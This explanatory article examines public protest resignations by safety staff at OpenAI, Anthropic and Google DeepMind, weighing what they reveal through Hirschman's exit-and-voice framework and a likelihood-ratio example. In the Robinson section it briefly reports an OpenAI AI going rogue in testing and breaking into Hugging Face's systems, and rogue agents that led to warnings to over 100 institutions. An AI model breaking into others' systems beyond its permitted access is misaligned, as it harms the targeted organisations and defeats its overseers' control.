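# Public resignations by safety staff at AI developers: what they reveal and what they change

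## What is a protest resignation?

In a protest resignation, someone leaves a post and says publicly that they did so because they disagree with the organisation's conduct. David Robinson announced in early October 2026 that he had resigned from OpenAI this way, in an essay for *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that the company was moving too fast to be careful enough. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

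Since 2024, employees have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and given safety or ethics as the reason. These companies, like Meta, are AI developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each departure raises two questions: how much outsiders can learn from it about the way the company handles safety, and whether it changes the company or the rules the company works under. The questions are separate because a resignation may be excellent evidence of a problem without changing the company, and one based on a misjudgement may still set off a public inquiry.

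### Kinds of departure

Most people who leave technology companies never explain why. In a quiet departure, the person gives no public explanation, or a neutral one such as a wish for new challenges, whatever the private reason. Protest resignation is also easy to confuse with dismissal, a move to a rival, and whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

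| Act | Does the person leave? | Is the reason public? | Does the person disclose new facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest resignation | Yes, by choice | Yes: disagreement with the organisation's conduct | Sometimes |
| Quiet departure | Yes, by choice | No, or only a neutral one | No |
| Dismissal | Yes, by the employer's decision | Sometimes, often in the employer's version | Not by the act itself |
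| Move to a rival | Yes, by choice | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Whistleblowing | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, to someone able to act on them |

Whistleblowing differs from protest resignation mainly in the last column. An engineer who sends a regulator internal test results and stays in the job is a whistleblower, while someone who quits and publishes only an opinion about the company's direction has resigned in protest but is not a whistleblower. Press accounts suggest that Robinson's essay is close to the second case, because they focus on his judgement of the company's pace and care, and the failures they mention were already public. A judgement from someone in his position can still be useful, but readers cannot check it as they could a leaked document.

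A dismissal is not a protest resignation, because the employee does not choose to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information before Robinson's essay appeared. TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's exit, reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Of the four departures, only Robinson's reflects an employee's decision about management. The distinction is less clear in practice, since people who expect to lose their jobs sometimes resign first.

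A resignation can also be both a protest and a move to a rival. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety research team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 with a public complaint about the company's priorities and joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, the same month. A better job is therefore another possible explanation for his departure, though wanting to do the same work somewhere more congenial does not prove that his complaint was insincere.

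Two departures in the same week of February 2026 show why protest resignations are hard to define. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in protest by any standard: she announced her departure in a *New York Times* opinion piece and gave the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT as the reason (Tech Brew, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril" and remarking on how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, and he planned to study poetry. Some readers will see the letter as a protest against Anthropic, and others as a farewell from a man who worried about the world in general and wanted a different life. Strictly, it is a public warning attached to a departure with no stated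 cause, and the number of protest resignations depends on whether such cases are counted.

Quiet departures are even harder to interpret. In an August 2024 article on the loss of safety researchers at OpenAI, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left the company, including the cofounder John Schulman. Such a list does not show that the people on it shared a grievance. Silence does not show that they had none, either, because some leavers have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company.

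### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard framework for understanding protest resignations comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two basic responses people have when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. Exit means withdrawing, as when a customer switches brands, an employee quits or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, by anything from mild grumbling to open revolt. One organised form of voice is a dissent channel, a formal procedure through which an employee can put a disagreement on record and receive an answer from someone senior.

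Exit, unlike voice, reaches managers through falling revenue. When customers leave, managers who want to keep their jobs look for the cause. Exit appeals to economists in large part because no customer has to argue with anyone. But managers can't tell from falling revenue alone what went wrong. Hirschman's example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the head can see enrolment falling. But those parents could have said exactly what had gone wrong, so their exit can weaken voice. Because the school is publicly funded, it also has little financial reason to find out.

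Hirschman was arguing here with Milton Friedman, who favoured school vouchers because they would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children to another school. Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to express it. The civic scholar Peter Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, adds that an administrator can count the people leaving without learning why they left or what would have kept them. If five safety researchers quit an AI developer in a quarter, management cannot tell from the number alone whether the cause is a safety problem, an unpleasant team leader, or a competitor with a larger budget.

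Voice supplies the missing reasons, but it takes time and effort and only works if somebody listens. In a workplace it also carries a risk that Hirschman's customers did not face, since the person who hears the complaint often controls the speaker's pay and promotion and may regard complaining as disloyal. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the conclusion of some later theorists that people have power over an organisation only so far as they can easily leave it. Schoppa argues that these theorists overlook how people with few ways to leave band together and speak up, and that what they say conveys more than their unhappiness.

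Whether a dissatisfied member chooses exit or voice depends on loyalty. Members can be sure of being able to leave, but staying to press for an improvement may achieve nothing. Someone with no attachment to the organization leaves early. A loyal member accepts worse odds, particularly if they think the leadership listens, and so stays longer and, at least in Hirschman's account, complains more before giving up.

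If that is right, a committed, long-serving employee who leaves has probably tried to fix things from inside first. Leike's case fits. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, as Fortune (2025) recalls. But critics of Hirschman note that loyalty can just as well produce silence, and employment researchers added a further response, neglect, for people who stay but disengage. A long career at a company is therefore not enough to show that someone raised objections internally before leaving.

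Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, with one falling as the other rises. A protest resignation combines them. Leaving shows that the person is serious, and the public statement explains why they left. Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice could work together. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, he described how the wave of people leaving the country in 1989 drove those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

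Hirschman's 1970 book already gave a reason why someone might leave an organisation and keep talking about it. A customer who switches to another brand of toothpaste no longer has to care about the old one. But some organisations produce things that nobody can get away from, such as a country's foreign policy or the quality of its schools, and people who leave them still live with the results. Hirschman thought the real choice in these cases was between voice from within and voice from without. Safety staff who resign from an AI developer are in this position if they believe what they say about the risks, because they still live in the world where the company releases its models. They give up their access and their vote in meetings, but they can speak to anyone.

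In a later essay, Hirschman recalled that he had treated voice as a burden and exit as generally free of one, except where loyalty got in the way. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, reminded him that people do not always experience protest as a burden. His assumption about exit also fails at AI developers, where resigning can mean giving up a lot of money. Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages, usually over several years. Someone who resigns normally loses any unvested shares, which can be worth a great deal if the company's value is rising quickly.

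Such a loss might make the resignation a costly signal, meaning an act that tells observers what someone believes because it would cost too much for a person who didn't believe it. But the loss may matter little, since a rival may replace the forfeited shares, and an early employee may already be rich.

### Safety staff and what outsiders can see

Hirschman was mainly concerned with what managers learn when people leave or complain. The public, legislators and investors start with much less information than any manager has.

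Safety staff are employees whose job is to study, test for or reduce harm from the company's AI models. Some do long-range research. The Superalignment team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was looking for ways to steer and control AI systems much more capable than people. Others test a model before launch to find out whether it could, say, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or they build the filters and monitoring meant to stop it from doing so. And some write the documents by which the company accounts for this work to the outside world. Robinson belonged to this last group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, describes him as having led transparency work on the safety team, and he had helped to draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's policy for dealing with dangerous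 capabilities in its models. All of these people have an awkward role, since they draw their salaries from the company whose launches their findings may hold up. (Hitzig was a research scientist who objected to advertising, so protest resignations at AI developers are not confined to safety staff.)

Safety staff who resign in protest often complain about safety culture, the shared habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or revenue. The term came into use in the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Leike used it without defining it when he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

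Culture in this sense is hard to observe from outside because it shows mostly during conflicts. Suppose a worrying test result comes in two days before a planned launch. Somebody has to decide whether to delay, and everyone in the room learns something from the decision. The public sees only a launch date and, usually, a safety report. Even an accurate report may not mention that the testers asked for another fortnight, or what answer they got. Written policies are similarly limited as evidence, because a company that takes its framework seriously can publish the same text as one that looks for the narrowest possible reading of it. Accidents do reveal something, but they come late and depend partly on luck, so a careful organisation can have a worse year than a careless one.

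The evidence visible to outsiders can be ambiguous. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin also reports. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it shows that a bad test result can stop a launch. It is also compatible with Robinson's complaint that the company rushes from one launch to the next, if the problem surfaced only shortly before release. An outsider who knows about the failed tests and the shelved launch still does not know whether people inside the company argued over the decision, or how any argument went.

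Departing staff have firsthand knowledge, at least of the discussions they took part in. That is why their resignations deserve to be taken seriously, though how seriously depends a good deal on who is leaving. The social scientist J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the wisest, most principled and most pragmatic people he knew, and argued that when such a person decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside, others should notice and act. Matias thinks Robinson would have been unlikely to quit a company whose problems were fixable.

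Statisticians measure the strength of that kind of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If, for illustration, Robinson were ten times as likely to resign in public from a company with a broken safety culture as from one with a sound culture, his resignation would have a likelihood ratio of ten. For somebody who falls out with every employer, the ratio would be close to one, and an observer would learn almost nothing from the resignation. Matias knew Robinson personally and could use that knowledge to judge which kind of person he is. Most readers of the essay had only Robinson's record and stated reasons to judge from.

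## What have staff said on leaving AI developers?

People who publicly left AI developers gave quite different reasons, though headlines tend to call every such departure a safety resignation. Their claims fall into four kinds. Some report specific facts about the company's conduct, for instance that a team struggled to get the computing power it needed. Some criticise the company's culture. Some object to a particular policy or contract, such as carrying advertising or working for the military. Others make claims about the whole industry, usually that competition is pushing every developer to move too fast.

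Outsiders can assess these claims in different ways. Somebody with access to the records could confirm or refute a claim about computing power. The existence of a contract is often public, so arguments about it depend more on values than on inside knowledge. A judgement of culture is about as reliable as the person making it. A claim about the industry's race can be true even if the speaker's own employer behaves better than its rivals. Most of those who left made more than one kind of claim, so the table gives the main one first.

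| Person | Announced | Employer and job | Safety staff? | Main claim | Also claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI, co-led the Superalignment team | Yes | Culture | Facts about conduct |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left April 2024 | OpenAI, governance researcher | Yes | Culture | Facts about conduct |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI, led "AGI readiness" | Yes | Industry | |
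| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI, safety researcher | Yes | Culture | |
| Steven Adler | January 2025 | OpenAI, safety lead | Yes | Industry | |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic, led Safeguards Research | Yes | Unclear, perhaps culture | |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI, research scientist | No | Policy (advertising) | |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | March 2026 | OpenAI, led robotics hardware | No | Contract (Pentagon) | Facts about conduct |
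| Alex Turner | July 2026 | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | Yes | Contract (Pentagon) | Facts about conduct |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic, trained models | No | Industry | Culture |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI, led transparency work | Yes | Culture | Industry |
| Sofia Liguori | October 2026 | Google DeepMind, research engineer | No | Contract (military) | Industry |

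Only three of the seven people who left in 2026 were safety staff.

### The departures of 2024

Leike's remark about "shiny products" was a judgement of culture, but he also made a checkable claim about computing resources. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the Superalignment team, and Leike wrote that the team had been struggling in recent months to get enough for its research, as Lawfare recounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

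Leike's co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier, but he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covers both statements and also reports that OpenAI had dissolved the team and folded it into its wider research.

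Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune that August that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for what would follow. He described a chilling effect on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He suspected the others had left for reasons like his, though he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

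Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, left in October. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes his exit as one of a series, but Brundage's own explanation was fairly mild. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he wrote that neither the world nor any leading developer was ready for AGI.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned soon afterwards, did complain about OpenAI in particular. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she wrote that the culture had changed since so many important colleagues left, and that she thought she could do more from outside. If earlier departures helped cause hers, a run of resignations does not show that each person separately found something wrong.

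Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years and announced it at the end of January. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". No developer had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals, and Adler argued that even a developer that wanted to act responsibly would have to speed up if its rivals cut corners. He made no specific accusation against OpenAI and said he would miss many parts of working there.

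### Advertising and military contracts

Four of the seven people who left in 2026 objected mainly to what their employer had decided to sell, or to whom.

Zoë Hitzig's essay on advertising in ChatGPT appeared on 11 February under the headline "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." In a passage quoted by longform.social, Hitzig wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationship problems, and she worried that advertising based on what they disclose could manipulate them. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the company to keep to this at first, but feared that the revenue would give it a strong incentive to override its own rules later. The first version of the product therefore could not prove her right or wrong. Altman had said in 2024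 that he hated ads and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling".

The other three resigned over military work, and their cases share a background. Early in 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared to operate on the Pentagon's classified network. It pressed for strict limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement, and Google announced one in April.

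Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) reproduces her post. Kalinowski had spent her career designing laptops, headsets and augmented-reality glasses, so she had no special expertise in whether a language model is safe, but her complaint did not require it. She objected partly to a fact about procedure, that OpenAI had announced the deal before it had properly defined the guardrails (Michigan Public, 2026). She called this "a governance concern first and foremost".

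Altman conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed", according to The Next Web (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed with the substance of the criticism, saying that the agreement made the company's red lines clear: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. In a second statement, printed in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that Kalinowski had not been head of all robotics, had not led robotics engineering and was not a researcher. This helps in judging how much she could have known, since some early coverage had made her sound more senior, but it has no bearing on whether the company rushed the deal.

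In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, Alex Turner describes how he fought the company's Pentagon deal from inside before he quit. He objected to the contract, but he also makes many claims about what particular people did. He writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon. He says he drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, that it was never evaluated, and that Google then quietly signed the deal. By his account, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed.

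Other people were present for much of this, so colleagues or internal messages could confirm or contradict Turner's account. He is also describing a campaign he lost. A manager who told him in good faith that Google would hold out, and was then overruled, might remember the same conversation differently.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in the week of 21 October. Hers seems to be the latest widely reported case as of early December 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and arms manufacturers. She stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick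 leave and holiday.

In her parting letter to colleagues, Liguori objected to more than the contracts. She wrote that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm, and called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in the present state of society. Biddle contrasts her with the researchers who had quit over what AI might someday do to humanity, because her main complaint was about what Google was already doing.

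Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori were all reacting to their employers' military work, especially the deals the Pentagon made with AI companies within a few months. Their resignations are good evidence that some staff could not accept those deals, but weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google tests its models.

### The race to superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was 27 and had done research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives".

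Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought agreements between American developers to slow down had become more feasible, and that stopping a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

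Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left after only four months, before any of his shares had vested. Gizmodo notes that he also acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

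He did make one claim about conduct, which was that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic supported part of this. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men.

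These replies make Coxon's description of opinion inside Anthropic fairly credible. But Hubinger and Marks hold much the same beliefs and kept their jobs, so the beliefs alone do not explain why he left. He disagrees with them about whether a worried person does more good inside the company, and outsiders can learn little about that question from his resignation.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company also wanted the industry to find a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. Coxon held a similar view, and Il Sole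 24 Ore reports that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the same appeal shortly before. Coxon and the company disagreed about whether a company that holds this view should keep racing until such an arrangement exists.

### Judgements of culture

Mrinank Sharma's letter of 9 February 2026 is the hardest to classify. He described a peril that came from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had seen, both in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to act on one's values, but he named no decision that he thought wrong, so the company had no specific criticism to answer.

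Northeast Herald's *‘World in peril’* presents the letter alongside the launch of a new Claude model a few days earlier and reported funding talks that could value Anthropic at about $350 billion. The timing is poor evidence that commercial pressure drove Sharma to leave, because Anthropic launches models and raises money so often that almost any resignation would fall close to one or the other.

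David Robinson was much more direct, writing in October that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that they become more serious as the models become more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Robinson asked readers to imagine AI agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospital computer systems.

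He did not blame individuals. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the pace of launches left them too little room for care. He thought AI companies in general were not being careful enough, and he wanted leading developers to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from turning into a disaster. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He thought new laws would not be enough and that developers would also need a new science of controlling autonomous systems.

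OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Like the shelved launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, these steps fit either side's account, since one would also expect a company working by trial and error to warn institutions after agents had gone rogue.

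### Safety and ethics leaders who left without a protest

Several of OpenAI's safety and ethics leaders left in 2025 and 2026 without complaining publicly. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage. Josh Achiam led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, then became chief futurist and later resigned. Within days of his resignation, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders.

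When Heidecke left, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told *Wired* that the company was training models much faster, that release cycles had become much shorter, and that it had bigger problems coordinating safety work than ever before. Robinson described the pace similarly, and Chen had no reason to make the company look bad. But Chen did not say that the pace was unsafe. Gizmodo's generous reading is that a young industry keeps discovering that its safety work belongs in a different part of the organisation. Its less generous reading is that OpenAI is cutting back safety procedures to ship products faster, though it concedes that it has no direct evidence for this.

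Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left less than a year after joining from Meta, where she had built up the company's AI ethics programmes. A person familiar with her role said she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement, according to Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. OpenAI thanked her and said that ethics there "doesn't live with one owner or team". Spreading the work across many teams might be a good way to get it done, or it might mean that nobody in particular has to do it. Bakalar has not said publicly which view she took.

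These departures may matter more than some of the more public ones. Heidecke ran the safety systems at OpenAI and probably knew at least as much as Robinson about what happened there when a test went badly. He might have been worried, satisfied or just tired when he left.

### Gaps in the record

No complete count of departures exists. AI developers do not routinely publish how many safety staff they employ, how many leave or why. One of the few figures available is an estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, that one group at OpenAI shrank from about 30 people to 16, which includes people who left for any reason. Without such numbers, nobody can say whether safety staff quit OpenAI more often than its other engineers do, or more often than safety staff quit Anthropic. Tech Brew points out that high turnover is normal at large technology firms. Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta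 and Behnam Neyshabur, announced that they had left for new ventures the week before Sharma did. Northeast Herald's story mentions them in one sentence near the end.

Journalists' lists also differ in whom they include. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Sutskever, whose farewell praised OpenAI's prospects. It does not mention Kokotajlo, Adler or Kalinowski. Entrepreneur's article on the February 2026 exits includes two departing co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI among the people raising red flags. Tech Brew describes their farewells as amicable, and adds that Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out.

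Attention has been even more uneven. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and attributes the difference mostly to timing, since public anger about data centres had been building for months. He also suggests that repetition made the warning seem more plausible, which can happen with true and false claims alike. The number of views therefore doesn't show how much a leaver knew. Leike's post had far fewer views than Coxon's, even though his claim about computing power was far easier to check than anything Coxon wrote.

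Reporters have also got basic details wrong. *Fortune*'s headline for *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, but the article correctly divides that time between two companies. *Il Sole 24 Ore* calls Sharma the head of security at Anthropic, but he led one research team. Some reports called Kalinowski OpenAI's robotics chief until the company objected. All three mistakes make the person who left sound better placed to know about the company's safety than they were.

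## How much should a resignation change an outsider's mind?

A resignation bears on whether the person who left believes what they say and on whether the company behaves badly. Much of the argument over Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic treated these as one question. His case helps separate them because he gave up shares to leave, then told a reporter that he had not seen the company compromise safety.

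### Why a sacrifice is informative

Anyone can post that AI might kill everyone, so readers who see only the post can't tell whether the researcher who wrote it is deeply worried or wants more followers.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be more informative than words, using education as his example. An employer can't observe ability directly, but if able people find a degree easier to get, there may be a level of education that is worth the effort only for them. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

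Worried and unworried employees differ mainly in what they gain from resigning publicly. Suppose that leaving costs either of them an amount C in pay and shares. A worried employee gains benefits worth W, such as a clear conscience or some chance of slowing things down. An unworried employee gains only side benefits worth P, such as attention. Each leaves if the benefit exceeds the cost. So if C is larger than P and smaller than W, only the worried employee leaves, and an observer who sees someone resign can conclude that they were worried.

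This inference fails if a rival replaces the lost shares, because C then shrinks towards zero. It also fails if people who aren't worried would resign for the attention. And observers need at least a rough estimate of C, which is hard to make when employment contracts are private.

Staying in the job doesn't show that an employee is relaxed about the risks, because a worried employee will also stay if W is smaller than C. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Only three people have made widely reported protest resignations since then: Coxon, David Robinson and Sofia Liguori.

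### Coxon's shares

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four. He kept the shares he already held in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Coxon has not said how large his Anthropic grant was. For comparison, *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Andrew Ho, a researcher who worked at OpenAI for eight months and was left holding $700,000 of its equity. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon may well have forgone a six-figure sum, but that is a guess based on one person's equity at a different company.

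The timing is more revealing than the amount. Someone who merely disliked the job, or wanted to start a company, had good reason to stay until November and collect the shares. Leaving in September suggests either that Coxon felt he couldn't wait or that he wanted to be able to say he had no stake in Anthropic, as he then did: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

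That remark about Coxon's conflicts of interest doesn't cover his OpenAI shares. If his warning frightens investors or leads to regulation, his savings lose value, and that risk makes him more believable. If talk of extinction makes AI look more powerful and therefore more valuable, as some critics think, he stands to gain. An OpenAI shareholder could also benefit from trouble at a competitor just before its listing, though Coxon accused both companies and was harsher about OpenAI.

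The cost of resigning also depends on what the person leaving thinks the shares are worth. Ho left OpenAI because he thought AI companies were hugely overvalued. Someone who believes that loses little, in their own eyes, by walking away from unvested shares, so giving them up is not evidence about safety. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may also care less about money, but because that fear makes the shares easier to give up, the sacrifice is still evidence of the fear.

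The main side benefit to consider is attention. Coxon's thread had reached 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Someone who expected that much attention might have resigned to get it. But Coxon's best guide was earlier resignations, and even Jan Leike's post had drawn only a small fraction of that audience. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) concludes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, his account of that week, that nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

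All this makes it likely that Coxon meant what he wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves. His statement that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety deserves some weight, because someone out to damage Anthropic could easily have claimed otherwise. But he spent only four months there, working on pretraining, and may have seen little of how the company tests and releases its models. If, for illustration, someone in his position would notice corner-cutting half the time, then seeing none is twice as likely at a company that cuts no corners as at one that does, which is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour.

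Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He was objecting to the race itself, however carefully anyone runs it, and he thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems, as The Next Web explains. Outsiders already knew that Anthropic was building more powerful models as fast as its rivals, but they could learn from Coxon that someone who had helped do this found it intolerable.

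### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a company with a poor safety culture averages 2 public resignations over safety a year, and a company with a good one averages 0.5. If resignations happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of n resignations when the average is m is mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ / n!, where e is about 2.718.

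The likelihood ratio is the probability of n resignations at the poor company divided by the probability at the good one. The n! terms cancel, leaving (2 / 0.5)ⁿ × e^(−2 + 0.5), or 4ⁿ × e^(−1.5). The last column of the table shows the updated belief of an observer who initially thought a poor culture and a good one equally likely.

| Resignations in a year | Probability if culture is poor | Probability if culture is good | Likelihood ratio | Chance that culture is poor, starting from 50% |
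|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 61% | 0.22 | 18% |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 0.89 | 47% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 3 | 18% | 1.3% | 14 | 93% |

A single resignation leaves the observer almost exactly where they started, while three in a year should nearly settle the matter.

One resignation in a year counts very slightly in the company's favour because the formula also takes into account the time without any others. Each resignation multiplies the odds of a poor culture by 4, but the time without another multiplies them by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, since a company with a poor culture would normally have more than one resignation in a year. News coverage encourages people to use the 4 and forget the 0.22, because journalists don't report on the months when no one quit.

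If non-disparagement agreements keep nine out of ten people quiet at both companies, the averages fall to 0.2 and 0.05. The ratio for a year with no resignations rises from 0.22 to e^(−0.15), or 0.86. The observer who started at 50 percent then moves only to 46 percent, instead of 18, so silence is barely reassuring. The ratio for a single resignation rises from 0.89 to 3.4, because public resignations are now rare at both companies but still four times as common at the poor one. If only the poor company silences its staff, the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, and the ratio for no resignations is about 1.35, which makes silence weak evidence that the company is the poor one.

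### Why real clusters say less

The example assumes two companies of the same size. A well-run company with four times as many employees would average 2 resignations a year, the same as the smaller company with a poor culture. An outsider should therefore compare resignations per employee, which is hard when AI developers don't publish how many safety staff they have.

Many people who take safety jobs were already worried about AI, and some will eventually decide that they can't take part in developing it, whatever their employer does. If this adds one resignation a year at each kind of company, the averages rise to 3 and 1.5, and the ratio becomes 2ⁿ × e^(−1.5). For three resignations, the ratio is then about 1.8 instead of 14, so they are much weaker evidence of which kind of company it is.

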